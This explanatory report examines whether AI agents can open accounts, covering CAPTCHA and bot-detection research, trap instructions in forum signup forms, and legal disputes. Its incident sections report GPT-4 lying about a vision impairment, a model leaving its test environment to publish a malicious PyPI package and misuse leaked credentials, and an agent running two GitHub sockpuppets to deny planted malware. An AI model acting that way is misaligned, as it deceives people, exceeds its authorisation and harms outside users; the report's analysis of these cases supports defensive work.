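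Traffic data could show which kind is turning up, but most of it comes from security vendors. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a report on 2025 by one of them, Human Security. Agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, and 77% of their activity was on product and search pages. Attacks from inside logged-in accounts that agents had created rose by 89% over the year. The summary gives no starting number, so the increase could be a few dozen attacks or many thousands. The data cover only the firm's own platform, and malicious software is often disguised. The cost figures don't depend on how a vendor classifies its traffic, and they support Castle's view for bulk registration on a single site.

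Neither agents nor AI-written scripts supply phone numbers. If a model could solve every CAPTCHA for free, the cheapest registration in the 2022 study would fall only from $0.0172 to $0.0157, because the phone number makes up most of the price. The most expensive would fall from $0.45 to $0.15. Free CAPTCHA answers would therefore help attackers most on sites that rely on difficult CAPTCHAs and ask for no phone number.

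AI may also increase what fake accounts earn, the other side of the inequality. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-leads the Cambridge research, says bots can now adapt their messages to seem more human, which could help fake accounts last longer. In the invented example at the start, raising the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would add $0.30 to the average account's earnings, more than the attacker would save if opening the account were free.

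## Telling software agents from people at signup

Fayolle and colleagues put widely used defences on their own sites and sent browser agents to them. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still recognise every agent they tested. The argument that login requirements are finished assumes that agents can reliably pass the checks on real sites, and this experiment came close to testing that assumption directly.

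### Six agents on ten test sites

The researchers built ten versions of one small website. One had no defences, and seven had one each: a robots.txt file, a filter on the name a visitor's software sends, reCAPTCHA v3, a visible CAPTCHA, a computational puzzle for the visitor's browser to solve, Turnstile, and Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools. The last two combined several of these defences.

Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the team started 1,449 visits to these sites. Six browser agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, made 1,079 of them. Scripts and simple downloading programs made another 330. Only 40 were human visits, all made by the researchers on two Linux computers.

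People got through every defence, and so did two of the six agents. The robots.txt file, the name filter and the computational puzzle stopped no agents. An agent's browser can do the puzzle's arithmetic as well as any other browser. The visible CAPTCHA was the best single defence and stopped most of the agents. Combining defences also stopped most automated tools, though Fayolle and colleagues warn that multiple challenges could make a site much harder for people to use. In some visits the team gave agents explicit permission to work around obstacles, but this did not improve their overall success.

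Some of the blocks depended more on the agent's developer than on the defence. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the visible CAPTCHA in all 20 attempts, and the researchers counted each refusal as a block. Such a block lasts only as long as the developer keeps the rule behind it. Other agents kept trying. One agent stuck at the CAPTCHA went to the vendor's own website and tried to create an account there with invented details, apparently as a way to get in.

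The visitors probably got through more easily because the team's own machines used university network addresses. Cloudflare's free tools let through even simple downloading programs that openly identified themselves, which the researchers attributed to the addresses' good reputation. The same defences might work better against attacks from less reputable addresses.

### Passing a check and going undetected

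For each visit, the researchers recorded the network address, the opening message of the encrypted connection, and properties that the browser reports, such as its version and screen size. The opening message lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports, and this list differs between programs. The researchers trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit. It was right 60% of the time using the address alone, 45% using the opening message alone, 93% using the browser's properties alone and 99.3% using all three.

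Agents running in a company's data centre were the easiest to recognise. An agent on its user's own computer uses that computer's connection and often its browser, so its network signals looked much like a person's, and the researchers had to rely mainly on browser properties. Several agents had stealth features meant to hide the automation, but these often made them easier to spot because they changed only some of what the browser reported, producing combinations that ordinary browsers rarely have.

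An agent can pass every check and still be recognisable, because a check has to decide quickly from the signals it collects, using a threshold that someone chose with honest visitors in mind. A visitor who scores 0.6 on reCAPTCHA v3 passes at Google's suggested threshold of 0.5, even if the visitor's browser has features that another detector would recognise at once. The researchers' classifier had all the signals and labelled examples of every tool, and its errors didn't lose any customers. Conversely, an agent that looks perfectly human still fails if it can't click the right part of a puzzle.

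Site operators who keep the signals from signup may be able to use this difference to pick out an agent's account after letting it in, but it is less clear how far they can rely on it. The classifier had already seen every tool it had to name, while a real site would also get visits from new ones. The small number of human visits is a bigger problem. The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, which leaves about eight human visits in each test. A classifier that got all eight right could still be wrong about almost a third of people (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Fayolle and colleagues repeated the test with ten random splits, but all ten drew on the same 40 human visits.

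The finding also covers only agents as their makers ship them. In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent they had built to avoid detection passed every check on their own benchmark, although defenders could still use the timing between actions as a signal. *Broken Gates* gives a more general reason for doubt: abusers can also acquire any signal that ordinary users can easily have.

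### How well agents solve CAPTCHAs

The visible CAPTCHA did best in Fayolle and colleagues' test, but models have been getting better at such puzzles quickly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every model fell well short of that. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues reported that leading models solved one common type, in which the user picks out an animal, every time, and a harder type called Bingo 80–90% of the time.

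Liu and colleagues responded by designing 27 new puzzle types based on tasks that are easy for people but hard for models, such as combining clues that appear one after another. People solved nearly all of the new puzzles, while the models' success rates were in single digits. That gap may already have shrunk. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) describes models trained specifically to operate screens, which beat general-purpose models on CAPTCHA benchmarks, most clearly on the puzzles from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. Every model still made errors on puzzles that involve imagining a scene from another viewpoint.

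*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), also from September, reports an even larger effect of training. On 4,000 puzzles of 20 types, two people averaged 94% and three commercial models scored between 49% and 69%. A small open model solved 11% before training and 72% afterwards. With five tries at each puzzle, a slightly earlier version solved 86%. If every try had had the same independent chance of success, five would almost always have been enough, so some puzzles must have been consistently hard for it. Four of the 20 types accounted for three-fifths of its remaining gap with people. A site that showed only those four would stop it more often, at least until someone trained a model on them.

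The gap between people and the trained model is about 22 percentage points. According to the formula in the 2003 CAPTCHA paper, telling the two apart by repeating the test would require honest users to complete about 13 times as many rounds as they would with a gap of 80 points.

Operators can also check how a visitor solved the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in June on ten types of puzzle. The best solved 90% of the plain versions and 62% of the harder ones. When the clicks and drags also had to fit the way the puzzle was meant to be solved, the best score was 45%. On the eight types with this extra check, the model that had led on the plain puzzles dropped from 88% to 24%. The researchers wrote these rules themselves and applied them in a simulation, so the drop on a commercial product could be larger or smaller.

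Even a 45% pass rate is a poor result for the defender if visitors can try again, since it means a pass about every 2.2 attempts. Liu and colleagues consider a 50% pass rate a critical failure for a security check. By contrast, someone whose assistant is opening a single account can solve the puzzle themselves if the assistant fails.

Making puzzles harder also shuts out people. In November, *GestaltBench* (2026) tested 16 prototype puzzles of four types on seven people and three models. People solved 66% and the models 21%. On one type, the models did better than the people, 83% to 57%. On another, the models solved none, but people solved only 32%. On the most promising type, people solved 96% and the models none. These figures are rough because there were only four puzzles of each type.

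Newer models have since overtaken most of those in these tests, so the rates for general-purpose models are probably lower than what an agent can achieve at the end of 2026.

### Detection by behaviour

A site can also track how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 undergraduates in May. Each visitor booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. Browser properties alone separated agents from people moderately well, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Behaviour alone scored 0.999. People typed more slowly than the agents and much less regularly. In a separate comparison, Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents, though a product that deliberately lets agents through would also do badly on this test.

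Behaviour can help when other signals are not enough. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that behaviour on the page could distinguish agents whose network signals looked alike.

Many older detectors sort visitors into people and bots, with no category for agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues trained four detectors on people and simulated bots, then tested them on sessions from a real agent. Three passed 30%, 35% and 39% of those sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but the researchers thought this was a coincidence. When they added "agent" as a third category and trained the detectors on examples of it, the detectors stopped missing agents.

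That success was shown only for one family of models using one kind of automation software. Choudhary and colleagues found that their detectors were picking up traces of that software, and found no evidence that the detectors recognised AI reasoning. Also, the people solved CAPTCHAs, whereas the agent filled in forms and read pages, so some of the difference between them may come from the task.

A detector can catch every agent and still be useless. In one of the paper's tests, a classifier that used only the straightness of the cursor's path caught every agent because it labelled every session an agent. Agents made up a third of the sessions in the data, so a third of those labels were correct. On a site where 2% of signups are automated, only 2% of the labels would be correct.

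### Why a good detector still blocks many people

Much better detectors have a similar problem. Suppose a site gets 100,000 signups, of which 2% are automated, and its detector catches 95% of the automated signups and wrongly flags 1% of people. If the site blocks everyone the detector flags, it stops 1,900 of the 2,000 automated signups but also blocks 980 of the 98,000 people. About a third of the 2,880 blocked signups are therefore from people.

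In general, if b is the automated share of signups, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, then the proportion of people among flagged visitors is

f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + tb)

The result depends heavily on b, which the operator usually doesn't know. Here is the same detector on sites with different amounts of automation.

| Automated share of 100,000 signups | Automated signups stopped | People wrongly blocked | People as a share of those blocked |
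|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 84% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |

A detector that works well during an attack can therefore do mostly harm on a quiet day, even with the same accuracy. For the same reason, a vendor's figures from heavily attacked customers are of little use for predicting how the detector would perform on a small forum.

If the operator of the site with 2% automation wants people to make up no more than one in a hundred of those it blocks, the detector can wrongly flag only about one person in 5,000. Confirming an error rate that low would require testing the detector on roughly 15,000 people without a mistake. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546 they collected. Even with no mistakes on those, the true error rate could be as high as 2.7%, which on the invented site would mean about 2,650 wrongly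 blocked people. Behavioural detection may still be worth using, but a near-perfect score in a small study isn't enough to establish whether an operator can safely block people automatically.

Operators can wrongly block fewer people by giving flagged visitors a puzzle instead of refusing them. If people and software solve it at the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for people and for their trained model, about 922 of the 980 wrongly flagged people get through, but so do about 1,362 of the 1,900 automated signups. The puzzle would work very well against scripts that can't solve it. Agents that can solve it remove much of its value and push the operator back towards choosing between blocking more people and admitting more software.

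### Who gets blocked by mistake

False alarms are more likely for people who use their computers in ways that a detector may associate with software, including many disabled people. In Wang and colleagues' data, some agents pasted text instead of typing it and jumped straight to what they clicked. Dictation software can also enter a whole phrase at once, and a person who navigates by keyboard or voice may click a button without moving a mouse.

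We can learn very little from the studies above about how often detectors flag such people. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from a collection of mouse movements, which leaves out anyone who doesn't use a mouse. Wang and colleagues' 56 undergraduates are unlikely to represent the range of ways people use the web. Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier research that raised accessibility concerns about the newer background checks, so removing visible puzzles has not put an end to such concerns.

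An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate among people who use assistive technology. Suppose they make up 2% of the 98,000 people on the invented site, or 1,960, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them, or 392. If it wrongly flags only 0.6% of everyone else, the overall rate is still about 1%, or about 980 people, but users of assistive technology account for 40% of the mistakes.

The puzzle that follows may not help the same people. Someone who can't see a picture puzzle needs another version of it, and someone with a tremor may find it hard to drag a piece precisely into place. A check on how the visitor solved the puzzle, like the one in Song and colleagues' test, could reject a correct answer because the person's movements were unusual. Device attestation, in which a visitor's device confirms some fact about them, wouldn't involve judging movements, but the visitor would need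 a suitable device.

Some of the 1,900 automated signups that the hypothetical detector correctly stops may come from harmless assistants, including those used by people whose disabilities make the form difficult. The site can't simply exempt visitors that call themselves agents, because that label is easy to fake.

### Trap instructions in signup forms

Some forum operators have tried a much cheaper method, which is to write something into the signup form that a language model will obey and a person will ignore. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a letter in September 2026 describing a survey of such traps on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Of the 477 forums that responded, 257 required newcomers to write a short application, and eight of those application forms included an instruction not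 meant for people.

The signup form on the largest forum in the network includes an instruction for bots to ignore the rest of the form and answer a simple sum. People are supposed to skip it, but a model may answer and so reveal itself. Another form has an instruction, written in invisible characters, to list a particular interest. Both are defensive uses of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text on a page as an instruction from its user.

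The letter's origin is uncertain. Its writer claims to be an autonomous AI agent that came across the traps while reading signup forms. When a commenter suggested that a person might be behind such letters, Schneier replied, "Possibly. Both of them read like AI speak," referring to this letter and another he had published with it. The writer says the survey tool is public, so others could check the count regardless of who wrote the letter. Schneier did not report checking it himself.

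If the count is right, only 3.1% of the forms have traps. The eight forums that use them have about 13% of the network's users (67,110 of 530,509), most of them on the largest forum. But according to the letter, only three of the eight traps require something a script could check. With the others, a moderator presumably has to notice the odd answer.

The traps catch only agents that obey stray text on a page. The same weakness lets malicious websites take control of an agent, so developers have good reason to fix it, and each improvement will make the traps less useful. The traps can also catch people. Someone who isn't fluent in the form's language might paste the question into an AI system for help with a reply, then submit its answer without realizing that it marks them as a bot. The form with the hidden instruction warns applicants that the forum will reject AI-generated applications,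 but an applicant who only wanted a translation might not think this applied to them.

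## Recorded cases of AI agents opening accounts

There are few public records of AI agents opening accounts on real websites. The most detailed come from organisations that were testing agents and logged every step, because a site's operator usually sees only that another account has appeared. An account that a researcher or propagandist ordered is evidence of what agents can do, while one that nobody ordered is also evidence of what agents are inclined to do in pursuit of another goal.

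### Early tests

The best-known early case dates from March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, had tested whether the model could act independently. In one episode described in OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 messaged a worker on an odd-jobs website to ask for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

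According to the center's later, fuller account, people steered much of the test. GPT-4 could not use a browser, so a researcher carried out the steps on the websites. The researcher had also suggested hiring someone, although the story spread as one about a machine that hired a human on its own initiative. The model did come up with the false excuse. The episode is evidence that a language model could talk a worker into helping, but very weak evidence that it could open an account. Site operators already faced people who paid workers to solve CAPTCHAs.

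In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial companies and others run on new customers.

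By the summer of 2026, agents had opened accounts on two well-known sites without anyone's help. Both sites let people register with little more than an email address, so these cases cannot show whether agents have become better at passing identity checks.

### An account at a software registry

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, opened an account that nobody had asked for. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

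The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry where programmers publish Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model planned to publish a malicious one and wait for the company to install it. Publishing it required a PyPI account.

The model needed an email address to register, and it needed a phone number to get an email address. It could not find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Eventually it found a less strict email provider that the registry had not blocked, and used an address from there to open the account.

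In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis with a timeline of the run, which came to 1,881 actions.

| Actions | What the model was doing |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
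| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them against a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Tried a second malicious package |

The search for an email address and a phone number took up about a quarter of the actions. Anthropic estimates that each run in this and similar incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If every action took about the same time, the search lasted roughly two and a half to eight and a half hours. A person who already has an email address can often sign up for a website in a few minutes.

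The phone check worked on that route because the model had no phone and no money, not because the check detected software. Someone who deliberately uses an agent to open accounts can buy it a verification code cheaply, so a check that delayed this model for hundreds of actions would barely slow an attacker with a small budget.

The registry's other weakness was its dependence on email providers. If a registry accepts addresses from every provider it has not blocked, the least strict provider determines how hard it is to register. Google had the same problem with free internet phone numbers a decade earlier. The registry's signup page also had bot protection, but the model still got an account. Anthropic did not explain in its timeline how the model got past this protection.

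The registry did better after signup. Its security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed and run it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware, so the harm to ordinary users was less than the number suggests. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

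The case has some outside confirmation. Hakan (2026) reported in *Edition 14* of the newsletter *readwrite* that someone posting as Boyd had independently identified the package, mlflow-ui. In an article for the newspaper *Der Standard*, Hakan credits a man from Vienna with stopping the software, whereas Anthropic credits the registry's automatic systems. Both accounts could be right if the systems acted on a person's report.

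### Whether the model knew that the site was real

In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had taken the registry to be part of the simulation. In September, the company withdrew that claim as too strong, because the only evidence for it was what the model had written in its reasoning. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

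At the registry's signup page, the model showed some of its clearest doubt that the internet it was using was simulated. At action 81, it wrote that the bot protection there "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading the package to the real registry would be an unacceptable attack on real users, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The model's reasoning clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

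Anthropic also rewound the run to action 81 and questioned the model, which put the chance that the registry was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. It also said that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful step, and that it would stop if it met an identity check that looked genuine. An identity check might therefore deter an agent that a phone check only delays. This evidence is weak, though, because the model never met such a check and contradicted itself under questioning elsewhere.

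Anthropic then altered the evidence and replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%. They made no clear difference to what it did, and it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

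A reminder to stay within the exercise became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since then, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns.

Anthropic delivered the decisive line as tool output, which is also how web page text usually reaches an agent. A plain notice on a signup form, saying that the site is live and that software may not register, might therefore stop some agents confused in this way, though nobody has tested this. The results with reminders suggest that the notice would have to appear at the last step. It would not stop an agent whose operator had told it to ignore such notices.

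### Two accounts on GitHub

AISI had a similar incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI staff set seven models a hacking challenge in 122 runs. They gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

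In the most serious case, the agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, according to passages from AISI's technical paper reproduced in Willison (2026). It seems to have wrongly thought that the project was connected with its task. It then opened a second account, posing as another person, to endorse the change. When a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it from the first account and backed up the denial from the second, timing the second message to arrive a few minutes later so that it would look independent.

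This was a Sybil attack with just two accounts. GitHub confirmed to AISI that the agents' activity violated its terms, which had not kept the agent out but gave GitHub clear grounds to act once it knew. AISI and GitHub then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.

The attack failed because a maintainer of the project refused to approve the code. The member of the public who had become suspicious of the code ran it only in an isolated test environment, although the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

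The second account was of limited use to the agent because the maintainer could read the code and reject it, however many accounts praised it. In an online poll, the same account would have counted as a full vote, and a person checking the result would have had no equivalent of the code to examine. A site that relies on human review can therefore tolerate some false accounts, as long as reviewers are careful and have time for the extra work.

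One agent also left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used those accounts. Because the later agents had not opened the accounts themselves, no check at signup could have stopped them.

In both incidents, the site could learn very little from the account about who was responsible. PyPI could remove a package and GitHub could suspend an account, but an email address that an agent has just obtained does not identify the AI company or government institute behind it. The sites learned who was behind the accounts because Anthropic and AISI told them, which an operator with bad intentions presumably would not have done.

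### How inclined agents are to open accounts unasked

AISI's figures give a rough idea of how often agents go beyond what their operators intended. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine affected runs must have been among the 43 with Mythos 5. That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover all kinds of unauthorised action, so the rates for opening accounts must be the same or lower. The runs were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

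The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no such filters attacked real targets. But AISI also saw the behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain it.

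Experts disagree about how to describe what happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the role of the people who set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised. Because developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this, Hobbhahn takes their failure as a sign that it is hard to do.

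The two views lead a site's operator to expect much the same thing. In both incidents, the agent had a difficult task and pursued an account as a step in one possible way to finish it, not as an end in itself. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they had been given. An agent sent on an ordinary errand may also run into a login requirement, and it doesn't need an unusual motive to try registering.

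During tests by Fayolle and colleagues, an agent tried to register with a CAPTCHA vendor, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. The attempt did little or no harm, and it would probably have gone unnoticed if researchers had not been recording the visit.

Cases like that are easy to miss when AI companies run large searches of their own records. After the July disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the three incidents Anthropic had already disclosed and a fourth it had discovered in August, but nothing else as serious. Of the four, only the Mythos 5 run seems to have involved registering on a website. But an agent opening a harmless account would not have counted as a serious incident, so the search is little help in estimating how common that is.

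Anthropic later published some milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts them into four categories, none of which is opening accounts. In the first three, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. In the fourth, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. This is the closest to a login requirement, because websites often issue such tokens to registered users. But Anthropic describes the model as getting around the restriction, which suggests that an agent facing a login requirement may also look for a way past it that involves no account.

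Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that flawed training exercises may be partly to blame for this behaviour, because some reward a model for cheating. To test this, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 sets of exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than any of the company's publicly available models in the comparison. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

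In a simulated hacking exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the company's simulation of the registry incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

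Developers also add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Those filters target hacking, though, and would presumably not block an agent filling in a signup form for a harmless reason. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the registry incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated.

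### Accounts ordered for influence campaigns

An agent's own inclinations matter much less when someone orders it to open accounts. The main public claim that this has happened on real social networks comes from the *New York Times*. In September, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents reportedly opened networks of fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with political posts.

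The article attributes this to security researchers and anonymous US officials. They said agents had handled every stage of the campaigns, from creating accounts to coordinating messages, and that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing so. They also called the campaigns crude. The claim is plausible, since the incidents at PyPI and GitHub show that agents can open accounts unaided. But there are detailed logs of what the agents did in those incidents, and the officials offered nothing similar.

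The figures that other outlets took from the article are about controlling accounts, not necessarily opening them. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarizes the article, but the only operation in the text with thousands of accounts is an Israeli one. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming elections. The company could have bought the accounts or registered them with a script before handing them to the model.

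Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the operation, which it called a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts. This confirms that someone created the accounts for the operation, but not whether agents filled in the sign-up forms. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek described the work as a safety experiment and conceded that the company should have told the platforms about it.

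The same summary says that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans and criticised Republicans. These accounts match a network that Meta had announced three weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that Meta had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, which also posed as ordinary Americans and criticised Republicans. The OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that the network had nearly 80,000 followers. The two networks are very probably the same campaign, or at least overlap heavily.

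If so, the part of the Iranian campaign that Meta found consisted of 35 accounts, with an average of about 2,300 followers each. Axios and the OECD say AI wrote the posts and managed the accounts, but neither mentions it opening them. Using AI to open them would have saved little. At the Cambridge index's average American price of $0.26 each, text-message codes for all 35 accounts would have cost about $9, and one person could have filled in the forms in an afternoon. The AI was probably far more useful after signup, for keeping up a steady supply of posts and replies that attracted followers.

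Registering thousands of accounts takes a lot of work, but when the accounts are on a few large platforms, scripts generally suit the job better than agents. Finding out which the operators used would require records of the signups, such as the timing of clicks and keystrokes. Platforms may have such records, but Meta's published figures count the accounts it removed and do not show how they were opened.

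Freely available models also limit what AI developers can do about ordered accounts. A developer can enforce a rule such as Claude for Chrome's refusal to solve CAPTCHAs as long as the model runs on the developer's own computers. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't detect this or cut off access. Platforms then have to catch the accounts themselves. Meta did so in both campaigns, though the Iranian accounts had been active during the first half of the year and had already gained followers.

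In the known cases, agents certainly opened very few accounts, one at PyPI and at least two on GitHub. By comparison, LinkedIn alone caught millions of fake accounts in half a year before browser agents existed. The true number of accounts opened by agents is certainly higher, because a case becomes public only if someone keeps logs and discloses them, or if a platform catches a campaign and officials talk about it. Without such logs, an outsider can establish little, as with the letter to Bruce Schneier about traps in signup forms, from a writer who claims to be an agent.

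The recorded cases may leave out the largest group, in which a person asks an assistant to sign them up for a newsletter or a shop and it works. Nobody writes an incident report about these sign-ups. The site gains a customer with a real email address, and the only evidence that software filled in the form is in signals the site may not have kept.

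## Whose permission an agent needs to log in or register

Someone who asks an assistant to sign them up for a shop has given it permission, but the shop may not have. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent, have been fighting over this in US courts since November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity says an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon says outside software must disclose itself and accept the platform's decision.

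### The two arguments

The argument for the user's choice has three premises:

1. An account holder is entitled to use the account.
2. People may choose their own tools for doing what they are entitled to do, as they choose a browser or a password manager.
3. An agent that follows its user's instructions is a tool of this kind.

Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

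The best objection is that the operator granted the entitlement on conditions, and one of them may concern software. The comparison with Safari is also weak, because Safari enters known text in known fields, while an agent chooses its own steps. The agents at PyPI and GitHub took some steps that nobody had asked for.

The argument for the platform's choice also has three premises:

1. An operator may decide who and what uses its servers.
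2. An agent brings another company into the transaction, so it is more than the customer's own equipment.
3. The operator can make a decision about agents only if they identify themselves.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). But someone who asks a friend to pick up a pizza doesn't need the restaurant's consent, and it is unclear whether an agent is more like the delivery app or the friend.

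A bigger problem is that an unlimited right to choose visitors' software would let operators ban ad blockers, price-comparison tools and even screen readers. Operators may also have selfish reasons for banning agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that targeted advertising doesn't work if no human sees it, and that Amazon has its own shopping assistant. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Perplexity made a similar complaint to the appeals court.

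A law could in principle require agents to identify themselves and also forbid shops to turn them away. If it only required identification, shops could easily block the agents that complied. Perplexity declined to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon block its agent.

The user's argument is weaker for registration than for logging in, because it depends on the user already having an account. The user can still say that the signup form is open to everyone, but the operator decides the terms for offering an account.

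### Access without authorisation

The main US law on this question is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking statute that allows both criminal penalties and civil suits. According to Rijo, to win a civil claim like Amazon's, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The statute doesn't say whose authorisation counts when a user and a website disagree.

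The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took up that disagreement in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that gathered people's social-network contacts in one place, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power continued from other addresses. The court accepted that the users' permission had arguably been enough at first, but said Power also needed Facebook's permission after the letter. The judges compared this to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can eject him even though the friend gave him permission to use the box.

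The same ruling held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Facebook won because it had told Power directly to stay off its site.

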